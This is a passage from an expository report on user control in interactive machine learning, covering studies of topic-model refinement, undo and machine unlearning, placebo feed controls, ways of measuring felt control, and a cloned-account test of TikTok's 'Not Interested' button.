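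After 75 objects, an update raised the program's accuracy from 80 to 85 percent. People did better when the update only removed mistakes, so that the program still failed on small blue squares but no longer on large ones. When the update introduced mistakes on other kinds of object, people did worse than those whose program had stayed at 80 percent, because they had to learn its weaknesses again. A user's own corrections could have the same effect if fixing one kind of mistake causes another that the user has no reason to look for.

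Ordinary training does little to prevent this. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers on 200 examples and again on 5,000, using data on reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. The classifiers' performance always improved, but compatibility ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. The researchers then added a penalty for new mistakes:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × ordinary loss on examples the old version got right

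Setting λ to 1 doubles the penalty for errors on those examples. The classifiers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility required a larger loss. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), a follow-up, describes the same trade-off.

### What twelve users noticed

Renner's first study of the airline complaints looked at how people experience side effects. Twelve people, most of whom had never used a topic model, spent up to 20 minutes refining the same ten topics. They could queue several requests and cancel any of them before clicking "save". The model changed only when they saved, and they could not undo a save. Afterwards, they rated four statements from 1 (no agreement) to 7 (complete agreement) and said which problem had frustrated them most.

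| Statement, in brief | Average rating | People most frustrated by this problem |
|---|---|---|
| The model updated quickly | 6.3 | 0 |
| It applied my refinements as expected | 5.6 | 1 |
| Nothing else changed | 4.1 | 3 |
| I could remember the model before my updates | 3.7 | 4 |

Eight of the 12 participants noticed changes they had not requested. Two liked them, three were indifferent and three were unhappy. One person removed some words and thought the replacements improved the topic. Another lost a topic and said, "a moment ago, I was satisfied with this topic, but now it's gone". Both changes could get the same instability score, although only one was welcome.

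Unwanted changes were harder to deal with when participants could not remember the earlier model. The person who lost the good topic could not say what had changed, and another had to read through all the words to check whether a requested change had happened. One participant never clicked "save" because she was afraid of having to start from scratch, so none of her requests reached the model, even though she had every refinement available. The person who saved most often did so 42 times and complained that there was no way to go back.

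These ratings come from only 12 people, too few to tell how common each problem is, but they show that someone can have working controls and still be afraid to use them.

### Waiting time

Latency bothered nobody in this study because updates took only 0.09 to 0.63 seconds. When Renner asked about longer waits, five people said that ten seconds would make no difference, and two thought it would help, one because a pause would make it clearer that something had changed. At 30 seconds, two people would have accepted the system as it was, while four wanted changes to the interface. Most rejected a wait of two minutes. These answers may be too generous, since people were only imagining the delay. Slowness was the most common complaint in Renner's later comparison, where the systems took 15 to 20 seconds on average to update.

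Waiting also makes a correction harder to evaluate. One participant worried that a 30-second wait would make it even harder to remember the earlier model. Slow updates may encourage people to make several requests at once, and then they cannot tell which request caused which change.

The program can respond sooner by making fewer passes over the text, but the model may not have converged by then. For the later comparison, Renner checked how quickly the model converged and then fixed the number of passes for each type of request. With Gibbs sampling, banning a word from the whole model took one pass and creating a topic took 20.

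Waiting time also depends on the size of the collection. In Fang and colleagues' system, ten passes took an average of 14 seconds for 8,990 tweets and 34 seconds for 20,000. Designers therefore have to test latency on collections as large as their users' own, because a program that feels immediate in a demonstration may be too slow for real work.

### History, previews and freezing

Since user control includes seeing and reversing changes, the features that Renner's participants asked for are part of it and not just conveniences.

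A history lets users compare the current model with earlier ones. Fang and colleagues built one as a tree in which each update creates a new model and users can return to any earlier model to try something else. Twenty people used both this system and a version without the tree. On a five-point scale, their agreement that they could remember the model before their updates was 3.9 with the full system and 3.1 with the other version. The full system also suggested words and topic labels, but these suggestions are less likely than the tree to explain the difference.

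Two researchers who used the system for their own work also used the branches. One trained 16 models on two branches, and the other trained 23 on five. Both judged their final model the best, so going back did not leave them with an older version.

A preview shows the effect of a change before the user commits to it. The participant who was afraid to save suggested highlighting what the model might look like after saving, similar to the preview of recommendations on the news site described earlier. For a topic model, the program would have to run the update to produce the preview, so the user would wait before deciding instead of afterwards.

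Freezing protects a topic from later updates. The participant who lost a good topic asked for this feature, and Renner recommends it. Freezing every topic except the one being refined could guarantee an instability score of 0, but it would make some requests impossible. If a user removes "united" from the baggage topic while the other nine are frozen, the model cannot reassign the word's occurrences to another topic. A program that offers freezing should explain this conflict instead of silently ignoring the request.

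### Three ways to reverse a correction

"Undo" can mean restoring a saved model, giving an opposite correction, or removing the influence of one past input. Suppose an email user mistakenly moves a hotel's sales message to Travel on Monday. On Tuesday, the user correctly files an itinerary under Travel and three sales messages under Advertising. The user then notices Monday's mistake. The email sorter uses naive Bayes, so its model consists of counts. Monday's message and the itinerary each contain "reservation" once.

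| | Messages in Travel | Messages in Advertising | "Reservation" in Travel | "Reservation" in Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the mistake | 4 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Tuesday evening | 6 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Restore Monday's saved model | 4 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Add the message to Advertising | 6 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Remove Monday's input | 5 | 9 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose a user moves a message to the wrong folder on Monday, and the email sorter learns from that move and keeps learning on Tuesday. Restoring the model saved before the move removes the mistake but also everything the sorter learned on Tuesday. Moving the message back keeps what it learned on Tuesday, but if the program stores this correction as a new example, the message is then labelled both Travel and Advertising. Removing Monday's input produces the model the sorter would have had if the user had never moved the message.

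The best method depends on what the user wants. Restoring a saved model works well for undoing the latest correction, because there is no later work to lose. A user who wants the sorter to learn that the message is advertising should relabel it, and the program should replace the old label instead of keeping both. A user who wants to withdraw the message altogether needs the third method, which researchers call machine unlearning.

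Unlearning a message is easy with naive Bayes because the model adds up counts, and the program can subtract that message's counts from the totals. A neural network has no such counts to subtract. Every update starts from the weights that earlier updates produced, so a mistake made on Monday also affects how the network learns from Tuesday's messages.

An opposite update can fail to reverse the original one. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) studied methods that use only the data to be forgotten. One of these, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the model worse at reproducing those data. They compared models that had learned from the same datasets in different orders and proved that, for a simple linear model, gradient ascent makes the difference between two such models' predictions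 grow exponentially. If each step multiplied the difference by 1.1, for example, it would be 117 times as large after 50 steps. The two models therefore cannot both end up matching a single model trained without the data.

In experiments on language models with roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters, the order of the training data also affected unlearning. After unlearning, the change in accuracy on a mathematics test sometimes differed by more than 20 percentage points between models trained on the same data in different orders. Unlearning was usually slowest when the model had learned the unwanted data last. With that order, gradient ascent lowered the log probability of the unwanted responses in the smallest Llama model by only 0.18, compared with 5.3 to 7.9 for the other orders. An opposite update may therefore work worst on the most recent input, which is also the easiest to reverse by restoring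 a saved model.

### How reliable unlearning is

The usual standard for unlearning is a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data. Training involves chance, so the comparison is between probabilities. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give a common version of the requirement. For every set of possible outcomes *S*,

Pr(unlearned model in *S*) ≤ *e*^ε × Pr(retrained model in *S*) + δ

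and the same must hold with the two models swapped. Smaller values of ε and δ make the requirement stricter. With ε at 0.1 and δ at 0, no outcome can be more than about 10.5 percent likelier for one model than for the other.

Yoon and colleagues argue that researchers often use "unlearning" for methods that only stop a language model from giving certain answers, rather than removing the influence of the data. Tests that reward wrong answers or refusals cannot show whether that influence is gone. Rephrasing the question, training the model a little further or storing its weights at lower precision can recover supposedly forgotten content.

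A model can also meet the standard without visibly changing. Triantafillou and colleagues call removing particular examples "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing everything the model learned about a concept. If a sorter has learned from 50 hockey messages, removing one may not change how it files hockey messages, including the one removed. The program has removed the message as asked, but a user who wanted it to stop recognising hockey would think the button was broken.

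In *Forgetting Similar Samples*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that most of the methods they tested failed to remove an example's full influence when similar examples remained in the training data. Even retraining from scratch failed their test, because they also count what the model learned from the similar examples. This is a serious problem for someone who wants to remove private information that appears in several places, but it does not show that retraining fails to remove the chosen example.

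Exact removal is possible in a large model if the developer prepares for it. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) recorded the order of the training examples, the random seeds and the other settings. To delete data, the system returned to a checkpoint (a saved state of the model) from before the data was first used and repeated the training without it. For a model with about 2.8 billion parameters, the result was bit-for-bit identical to that of a separate run without the data.

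The method can require repeating much of the training. An input at a random point in training falls halfway through on average, so deleting it means repeating about half the work. Deleting nine inputs at random points means repeating about 90 percent, because the earliest falls about a tenth of the way through on average. The result also depends on keeping the remaining examples in their original order and grouping. Closing the gaps left by the deleted examples gave a different model, so more than one model can fit the description "the model trained without these data".

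Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, use checkpoints to approximate the removal of unwanted data with less computation. They train an old checkpoint on only the unwanted data, record how its weights change, and subtract a multiple of that change from the current model. Unlike restoring the checkpoint, this keeps what the model learned later. The method often did better than existing ones, even with checkpoints from long before the model saw the unwanted data, although closer checkpoints worked better. They still describe precise reversal in large language models as a major challenge.

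Checking the result is also difficult. *Towards Reliable Testing of Machine Unlearning* (Mazhar and Galhotra, 2026) shows that standard checks can miss influence that reaches the output indirectly. For instance, a hiring model might stop using an applicant's age but still use their graduation year. Effects can also cancel out on average but remain strong for one group. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) adds that a test can detect a deletion only if the deletion makes a distinguishable difference to something the tester can observe.

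As of 2026, a user of a large model has little reason to trust a "forget this" button unless the developer can say which data it removes and how. Undo is easier to provide in small interactive systems. A program that saves its starting model and every correction can undo one correction by reapplying the others to the starting model, which may take only seconds.

One participant in Fang and colleagues' study asked to be able to undo any earlier request directly instead of working back from the latest. But later requests can depend on earlier ones. If the user undoes the request that created a topic, a later request to add a word to that topic can no longer be carried out. The program would have to show the user which later requests would no longer apply before undoing the earlier one.

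## How felt control compares with measured control

A program can compute adherence, instability and latency without self-reports, but felt control has to be reported by the user. Users may overestimate or underestimate their control. For example, they may overestimate it if they overlook a request that failed or take credit for a change they did not cause.

### Ninety-five people and three systems

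In *Digging into User Control*, Smith-Renner and colleagues collected evidence of both felt and measured control from the same people. They paid 100 participants, hired through the freelancing site Upwork, $20 each. Participants imagined writing a travel blog post about common airline complaints and spent 20 to 45 minutes improving a ten-topic model of the airline tweets. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three systems, which looked the same but used constraints, priors with Gibbs sampling, or priors with variational inference. Every request took effect immediately, and participants could undo it. The analysis excludes five people whose questionnaires did not match the program's records, for instance because they rated refinements they had never used.

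Afterwards, people rated their agreement with statements about the system from 1 to 7. The table sets their answers beside the computed scores.

| | Constraints | Priors with Gibbs sampling | Priors with variational inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed adherence | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| "The tool made the changes I asked it to make" | 4.6 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| Computed instability | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
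| "The tool made unexpected changes beyond what I asked it to make" | 3.8 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Seconds per update | 19.3 | 15.2 | 20.4 |
| Share who disagreed that it updated quickly | 75% | 68% | 75% |

The systems differed significantly on all three computed measures, but the ratings differed significantly only for adherence (*p* = 0.042). Smith-Renner and colleagues conclude that participants noticed when a system did not apply their input, but not how much else it changed.

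That contrast is weaker than it sounds. Average ratings differed slightly more for instability than for adherence (a range of 1.2 points against 1.1), but individual answers about instability also varied more. The paper reports *p* = 0.105 for instability, with a test statistic of 5.6. When this test compares three groups, though, *p* is approximately *e* raised to the power of minus half the statistic, which is 0.06 here. The same calculation for adherence gives 0.043, almost exactly the published value. The evidence that people noticed instability is therefore nearly as good as the evidence that they noticed adherence, and neither is strong.

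Ratings of individual refinements allow a better comparison of felt and measured control. For each refinement, the next table gives computed adherence, followed by people's average agreement, out of 7, that the system had carried it out as they asked.

| Refinement | Constraints | Priors with Gibbs sampling | Priors with variational inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add word | 0.62 / 4.6 | 0.99 / 6.1 | 0.96 / 6.5 |
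| Change word order | 0.06 / 2.9 | 0.67 / 4.9 | 0.53 / 5.2 |
| Create topic | 0.53 / 6.1 | 1.00 / 6.0 | 1.00 / 6.3 |
| Split topic | 0.88 / 5.9 | 0.80 / 5.6 | 0.94 / 6.9 |

People noticed when the system failed to add or reorder words, which they could check by looking at the list, but not when constraints left out about half of the seed words for a new topic. Smith-Renner and colleagues suggest that it is hard to tell a perfect new topic from one that is good enough. The topics may also in fact have been good enough, in which case the adherence score was too strict. Participants created only 0.5 topics each on average, so that row is based on few ratings.

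Participants found the tool slow. Agreement that it updated quickly averaged 2.7, and when describing what they disliked, 42 of the 95 mentioned slowness, 21 a lack of control and only two instability. Two others said they liked instability. People do seem to notice latency, even though speed ratings did not differ between systems. In Renner's earlier study, where updates took less than a second, agreement averaged 6.3. Participants in the later study had also practised on a faster tutorial, which one of them said raised expectations.

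Almost all participants in the study by Smith-Renner and colleagues thought they had improved the model, but only 42 percent had done so according to the coherence score. The paper puts the share who thought they had improved it at 98 percent, but its chart shows 81 percent for constraints and 97 percent for each of the other systems, or about 92 percent overall. The 98 percent matches the share who thought the final model was no worse.

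The participants may have been right. Coherence considers only the top words of each topic and weights every topic equally, whereas someone planning a blog post may care about four topics and ignore the rest. Wikipedia, the reference text, also lacks many of the words in the tweets. But people who have just spent half an hour on a model have a reason to think well of it. A blind comparison of the original and final models by other people would have helped show whether the participants were right.

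More fundamentally, the researchers did not vary adherence and instability independently. The systems using constraints and priors with Gibbs sampling had the same instability, so comparing them comes closest to isolating the effect of adherence, but the system with priors was also four seconds faster. The two systems with priors had similar adherence and very different instability, but they also differed in latency and coherence. A cleaner experiment would use a single system, set to ignore a fixed share of requests for some people and to change words in untouched topics for others.

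### Controls that do nothing

Someone who sets a social-media feed to show more popular posts can't easily check whether the setting worked. In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) studied how people respond to such controls through interviews and an online study. People were more satisfied with their feed when they had a control, whether or not it worked. When the posts did not match their expectations, they often took responsibility for the mismatch, even if the control only shuffled the feed.

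The effect was large, about one point on a seven-point scale. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, including Vaccaro, tested it again in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (2025), with 762 people drawn from a random sample of US households. Each participant browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, and others an identical-looking slider that showed a random portion of the feed. A third group had a button that only swapped the first two threads. The rest had no control and saw the feed in either chronological or random order.

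These groups allowed the researchers to test four explanations of why a placebo might satisfy people.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People expect the slider to improve the feed | Those who use it feel more in control and therefore more satisfied | Supported, but the effect was small |
| People like having a control available | Those who leave the slider alone are also more satisfied | Not supported in the main experiment |
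| Clicking is satisfying in itself | The swap button raises satisfaction | Not supported |
| Random order makes a feed more interesting | A shuffled feed with no slider raises satisfaction | Not supported |

The largest estimated difference in satisfaction between any two groups was 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, between people with the working slider and people with a shuffled feed and no control. The estimated effect of merely receiving the placebo was therefore no larger than that. Only about 30 percent of those who had a slider used it, which helps explain why the averages differed so little. Using the placebo raised the estimated probability of a high rating for control from 8 to 12 percent. But people chose whether to use the slider, and those who did may have differed from the others in ways the researchers' statistical adjustments missed.

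Follow-up experiments recruited more people who browsed their own Twitter feeds, as participants in the 2018 study had, but the effect was still small. One remaining explanation is that the earlier feed showed only ten posts at a time, so moving the slider, even a fake one, brought up posts that people could not otherwise have seen. In the newer experiment, they could scroll. If so, part of the original placebo effect came from a useful function of the slider that its label did not mention.

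For measuring control, the similarity between the two sliders' effects matters more than their size, because asking users whether they felt in control would not have shown which slider worked. Using the working slider multiplied the odds of a high control rating by an estimated 1.3, and using the placebo multiplied them by an estimated 1.5, with wide and overlapping ranges.

### Corrections that change nothing

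Felt control can also come from a coincidence. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan had 153 people review photographs with boxes around human faces, supposedly drawn by a program but actually drawn by the researchers. Everyone saw three rounds of 30 pictures, with 18 mistakes in total. For some people, accuracy rose from 70 to 90 percent over the three rounds, for others it fell from 90 to 70, and for the rest it stayed at 80.

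About half the participants corrected the boxes. The researchers told them the program would learn from their corrections between rounds, and made them wait 45 seconds while it supposedly did so. The other participants only said whether each picture was right and believed their answers would go to the researchers, but neither group's input had any effect.

People who made corrections thought the program was less accurate and trusted it less. Both effects were statistically significant but small, accounting for roughly 4 to 5 percent of the variation in people's answers. The effect was the same whether or not the program's accuracy improved, although the researchers had expected corrections to raise trust when it improved and lower trust when it did not. They suggest that fixing a box makes a mistake more memorable, because people spend longer on the pictures the program got wrong.

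Among people who made corrections, those who saw accuracy rise were more likely to agree that the program correctly used their information than those who saw it stay constant. Their inference was reasonable, because the researchers had promised an update and the results then improved, but it was false. A user whose email sorter improves after an unrelated software update could make the same mistake.

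Unlike the other group, the people who corrected the boxes also expected the program to learn and had to sit through the pauses. In the first of three new experiments in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) separated the effect of correcting boxes from the effect of expecting the program to learn. Some people corrected boxes and others only judged them, and within each group, some believed the program was updating and some did not. The program's accuracy was always 80 percent.

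Believing that the program was learning made no significant difference to anything the researchers measured. Correcting boxes made people think that the program had got worse over the three rounds, but this effect was only just statistically significant. Honeycutt and colleagues write in their introduction that people who made corrections trusted the program less and found it less accurate, but neither difference is statistically significant in their results, although the difference in perceived accuracy comes close. The 2020 finding on trust has therefore not been repeated, even though the new experiment reused some of the old data.

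Two of the experiment's four groups were reused from the 2020 study: those who corrected boxes and expected updates, and those who did neither. Each main comparison has one old and one new group on each side, so any general difference between the years should roughly cancel out. But the experiment cannot show whether corrections matter more when people expect an update, because a difference between the years would produce the same pattern in the results.

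### Whether the task has a right answer

The other two experiments replaced photographs with passages from history and computer-science textbooks. A real classifier guessed the subject of each passage and listed the five words that had influenced it most. One group gave no feedback, a second corrected wrong guesses and rated how relevant the words were, and a third also edited the list. The groups that gave feedback believed the program was learning from it, but as before, the program never updated.

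| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Photographs | Textbook passages | The same passages in varied order |
| Participants | 107 online workers | 144 online workers | 94 students |
| Effect of more detailed feedback on trust | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Effect of more detailed feedback on estimated accuracy | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
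| Actual accuracy over three rounds | Constant | Constant | Constant overall |
| Estimated accuracy over three rounds | Fell | Rose | Rose |

Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the contrast to the kind of judgement involved. Whether a box contains a face is a matter of fact, so correcting the box means fixing a faulty program's mistakes. There is no single correct list of the five most relevant words, so editing the list feels more like teaching the program the user's own way of thinking. They connect this to earlier research in which people preferred systems they could adjust to their own taste.

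The idea is plausible, but these experiments are weak evidence for it. People who gave no feedback also thought the text classifier was improving, so giving subjective feedback cannot explain the rise. Other participants, who corrected the classifier's guesses about the subject, which did have a right answer, trusted it no less than those who corrected nothing. Effort might explain the results just as well, because choosing between history and computer science takes less work than redrawing a box. Unlike the face detector, the text classifier also showed explanations for its guesses.

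Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge that they never varied subjectivity directly. An experiment could vary it by giving all participants the same photographs and asking some to box the faces and others to box whatever makes the picture interesting. Both groups would do a similar amount of drawing, but only the face task would have a right answer.

The 2020 result on trust also conflicts with the email experiments described earlier. In those experiments, people who could give feedback to a weak classifier trusted it more, although it never used their feedback either. They corrected labels or named words instead of drawing boxes, and they answered different questions about trust.

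### What the questionnaires ask

Researchers usually measure felt control by asking people to rate a statement, but the statements differ in what they ask about.

| Statement | Used by | What it asks about |
|---|---|---|
| "I felt in control" | Hsu and colleagues | Being able to act, or having succeeded |
| "The feed was the result of forces I couldn't control" | Hsu and colleagues | Who or what determined the output |
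| "The tool made the changes I asked it to make" | Smith-Renner and colleagues | Whether requests worked |
| "The system correctly uses my feedback" | Honeycutt and colleagues | A process the user cannot see |
| "The system performs reliably" | Honeycutt and colleagues | The quality of the system |

A single statement is quick to answer and, if it is specific, easy to interpret. The statement about requested changes is specific, but people answer it by reporting what happened rather than how they felt. "I felt in control" is about feeling, but it is ambiguous. In Hsu and colleagues' follow-up experiments, people who had a slider and didn't use it felt more in control than people without one, but they were no more satisfied. The researchers suspect that people who left the slider alone meant they could have changed the feed, while those who used it meant they had changed it.

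Combining several statements can average out quirks of wording, provided that they measure the same thing. Hsu and colleagues added up two statements about control, after reversing the one about outside forces. The correlation between the two was only 0.36, compared with 0.66 for their two statements about satisfaction. A standard formula estimates the reliability of a two-item scale from the correlation *r* between its items:

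reliability = 2*r* ÷ (1 + *r*)

This gives a reliability of about 0.53 for control and 0.80 for satisfaction, where 1 would mean no random error. Researchers often look for at least 0.7. An unreliable scale makes real relationships look weaker, so the link between using a slider and feeling in control may be stronger than estimated. The low correlation may also mean that the two control statements measure different things, in which case they should not be added together.

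A longer questionnaire may not measure control. The three statements in Honeycutt and colleagues' trust scale are that the system is reliable, that its output is as good as a competent person's, and that it is easy to follow. Users could agree with all three even if the system uses none of their corrections. The experiments are therefore evidence of how giving feedback affects trust. Only the separate statement about the use of feedback comes close to measuring felt control.

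### Agency scales and intentional binding

Psychologists have their own measures of the sense of agency, the experience of causing something through one's own actions. The Sense of Agency Scale is a questionnaire of 13 statements about life in general, such as whether people feel in full control of what they do or feel that their actions just happen. It measures a fairly stable trait, so researchers would not expect half an hour with a topic model to change someone's score. It is more useful for checking whether people who generally feel in control respond differently to a system. Hsu and colleagues used a short locus-of-control measure this way, giving it to participants before they saw the feed. Rewriting the scale's statements to be about a particular program would make them more relevant, but the new version would need its own validation.

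Intentional binding is an indirect measure that does not ask about control. A participant presses a key, hears a tone about a quarter of a second later, and uses a fast-moving clock hand to report when each event occurred. People tend to place a voluntary press later than it was and the tone that follows it earlier, so the two seem closer together. To allow for ordinary errors in reading the clock, the experimenter also measures each event alone:

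binding = (error for press with tone − error for press alone) + (error for tone alone − error for tone after press)

In a made-up example, someone places the press 5 milliseconds too early when it occurs alone and 10 milliseconds too late when a tone follows. They place the tone 10 milliseconds too late when it occurs alone and 35 milliseconds too early when it follows a press. The judged time of the press shifts 15 milliseconds toward the tone, and that of the tone shifts 45 milliseconds toward the press, so binding is 60 milliseconds.

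Measuring intentional binding, the perceived shortening of the time between an action and its result, avoids the ambiguity of "I felt in control" and makes it hard for people to give the answer they think the researcher wants. However, psychologists disagree about what it measures. They have found similar shortening when people watch one event cause another without acting themselves, so binding may reflect a belief about causes in general.

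Binding is also poorly suited to interactive machine learning. The usual experiments involve delays of less than a second, whereas the topic models took 15 to 20 seconds to update. Even with a fast system, binding reflects the connection between an action and the next event, not whether that event was the right one. An email sorter that instantly moves a message when the user drags it might produce strong binding and still misfile the next message. A placebo slider that immediately reshuffles the feed could also produce strong binding.

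"Agency" can also mean something other than control over a model. Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026), in *Am I in Control?*, studied how the design of TikTok's feed affects users' sense of agency. They were concerned with designs that capture attention and may keep people watching when they haven't decided to. Small changes to the feed supported the sense of agency, but the version participants liked best, which divided the feed into pages, had subtler measured effects. A feed could help people stop watching and still learn nothing from their corrections, so a higher agency score in such a study is little evidence of user control as defined here.

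### Undoing and quitting

People's actions are another source of evidence, and a program can record them without interrupting anyone. But the same action can have several causes. In Smith-Renner and colleagues' experiment, 36 of the 95 participants used undo a total of 58 times, or for about 2 percent of roughly 3,000 requests. If people undid requests because the system had failed to carry them out, they should have undone the requests with the lowest adherence most often.

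People undid 10 percent of their requests to delete a topic, although deletion always worked perfectly. They never undid the creation of a topic, even though constraints left out about half of the seed words. Smith-Renner and colleagues suggest that people were deleting topics to see what else would change. Using undo may therefore be a better sign of feeling safe to explore than of dissatisfaction.

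Stopping early is equally hard to interpret. People using constraints stopped after 31 minutes on average, compared with 33 and 35 minutes for the other systems. Smith-Renner and colleagues think these users may have given up because the system seemed to ignore them. That explanation fits the low adherence, but the difference in time was barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and everyone had instructions to spend about 30 minutes. People may also stop early because they are satisfied. Asking them why they stopped would distinguish the two reasons.

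Repeated actions are more informative when combined with a record of what the system did. One participant tried three times to change the order of words and reported that nothing happened. A log of three identical requests in a row, with the word in the same place after each, would be good evidence of a failure that the user had noticed. A click count alone would not be good evidence, because the news readers also clicked "like" repeatedly to make a slow list update.

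### Comparing scores across studies

Ratings of felt control can reasonably be compared across studies that share a system, a task and similar wording. Renner's 12 participants used almost the same algorithm, priors with Gibbs sampling, on the same tweets as one group in the later experiment. On average, they rated their agreement that the model applied their refinements as expected at 5.6, and the later group rated their agreement that the tool made the requested changes at 5.5. Renner's participants rated the statement that nothing else had changed at 4.1. The later group rated the opposite statement at 3.5, which becomes 4.5 when reversed. The first study is small, but the similarity of the results is encouraging, especially as updates in the later study took many times longer.

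Most other comparisons are much harder to defend. Hsu and colleagues converted their results to a seven-point scale to compare them with those of Vaccaro and colleagues, but the two studies still differed in their feeds and participants. Another common way to compare studies, dividing each difference by the spread of people's answers, has the same limitation. It doesn't make a large effect on trust equivalent to a large effect on "I felt in control", because the two questions measure different things.

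Expectations also distort ratings, because people judge a system against what they thought it would do. A 15-second update can seem slow after a fast tutorial, and an unchanged program can seem responsive if people were told it would learn. Hsu and colleagues did not ask participants what they expected from the slider, since asking can change expectations. They recommend that future experiments ask only some participants, to measure the effect of the question.

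A more direct way to compare felt and measured control would be to ask about individual requests. A researcher could make a slider work on half of its moves, chosen at random, and ask after each move whether it had worked. The useful figure is the difference between two shares:

sensitivity = share of working moves that the user says worked − share of fake moves that the user says worked

Suppose one person says yes after 80 percent of the working moves and 75 percent of the fake ones, while another says yes after 60 percent and 10 percent. Sensitivity is the difference between the two rates, so the first person scores 0.05 and the second 0.50. The first would probably report feeling more in control, but the second is much better at telling when the control has failed. Unlike an average rating, sensitivity has the same meaning for a feed, a topic model and an email sorter, although it still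 depends on how large the effects of a working control are.

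## Testing the controls on recommendation feeds

Recommendation feeds are harder to test than topic models, whose word lists anyone can compare before and after an update. People outside TikTok or YouTube cannot inspect the model, and the videos change constantly even when a user requests nothing. Researchers therefore compare the videos they are shown with and without using a control.

### Two kinds of signal

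A feed learns from explicit signals, such as likes, follows and clicks on "Not interested", and from implicit ones, such as how long someone watches a video. Implicit signals are far more common, since people produce them just by using the app. Some platforms let users reset or refresh the feed.

The two kinds of feedback conflict when people watch things they would rather not see. Someone who is trying to give up gambling might watch a betting tip to the end and then mark it "Not interested", which counts against showing more betting videos even though the viewing counts in favour. TikTok users reach the button through the Share menu or a long press, so they may have to linger on an unwanted video to reject it.

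*Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which recommenders gave priority to people's past behaviour over their stated wish for more diverse or worthwhile content. Neither is always the better guide to what people want. People who ask for documentaries and never watch them may have been too optimistic about themselves, and a feed can also change what its users want. But only the stated wish is a request, so a test of user control has to check whether the feed follows it.

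### Cloned accounts on TikTok

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested this on TikTok's main feed with automated accounts. Two accounts with different histories would get different videos anyway, so the researchers cloned accounts to make the comparison fair. They recorded the data that the TikTok app sent about one account's viewing, altered it to look as if it came from a new account, and sent it to TikTok again. In a check, four clones received about as many cooking videos as the original account and many more than new accounts did.

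Each run of the main experiment had three phases of 200 videos:

1. **Show interest.** An account searched for a topic and watched the first 25 results. It then went through its feed, watching videos on the topic to the end and skipping the others within two seconds.
2. **Reject the topic.** The researchers made four clones. Two of them skipped every video. The other two watched each video on the topic and then marked it "Not Interested".
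3. **Return to it.** One account of each type continued as before, while the other went back to watching videos on the topic.

The feed adapted quickly in the first phase. Of the 200 videos shown to the account interested in cooking, 89 were about cooking, compared with 17 for an account that skipped everything. For sports betting, the figures were 89 and 3, and for fitness, 76 and 3.

To measure the effect of rejecting a topic, Kaplan and colleagues first ran a separate test on cooking, with two accounts for each behaviour.

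| What the accounts did with cooking videos | Cooking videos in the feed |
|---|---|
| Continued to watch them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them, then marked them "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

Skipping cut the share of cooking videos by about half. The button cut it by 84 percent, to a level not significantly different from that of an account with no known interests. The button worked even though the accounts had just watched the videos they rejected, so the explicit signal outweighed the implicit one. Marking videos without watching them first might have worked even better, but no account did this.

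The next table shows the results of the main experiment, with five runs per topic. A relapse means the account that went back to watching a topic saw significantly more of it than the account that kept rejecting it.

| Topic | Runs in which the button beat skipping | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after using the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
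| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The button's effect therefore lasted better than the effect of skipping, but renewed viewing could still override it. The test could only detect large relapses. If the account that continued to reject a topic saw 5 videos on it out of 200, the other account would have had to see about 17 for the result to count as a relapse. Relapses may have been less common for betting because betting videos are rare, which gave the accounts fewer chances to start watching them again.

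Whether a relapse is a failure depends on what the user wants. People who rejected cooking videos but have since changed their minds would want the feed to respond when they start watching them again. Someone who has spent weeks rejecting betting videos and then watches a few late one night may want the earlier instruction to stand, although the feed receives much the same signals in both cases.

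Kaplan and colleagues warn that a statistically detectable change may still fall short of what users expect. Many TikTok users say the button does not work, and the researchers do not think their results prove those users wrong. Cooking still accounts for 4.75 percent of videos, or about one in 21. That would hardly bother someone bored with recipes, but the same share of betting videos could be a serious problem for someone with a gambling addiction.

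Real users are also unlikely to be as persistent as the program, though the program made mistakes. It used ChatGPT to identify videos from their captions and other text, and ChatGPT missed about a fifth of the videos that people judged to be about cooking. The feeds therefore probably contained more cooking videos than reported, and the accounts would have left some of them unmarked.

The experiment did not examine what else changed in the feed when the cooking videos disappeared, so in the terms used for topic models, it measured adherence but not instability. It also did not test TikTok's keyword filters or its option to refresh the feed.

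### Mozilla's study of YouTube

An earlier and much larger study for the Mozilla Foundation, *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), used real people. Volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. The analysis covered 22,722 people between December 2021 and June 2022, and 6,147 of them rejected at least one video (methods chapter, *Quantitative study*).

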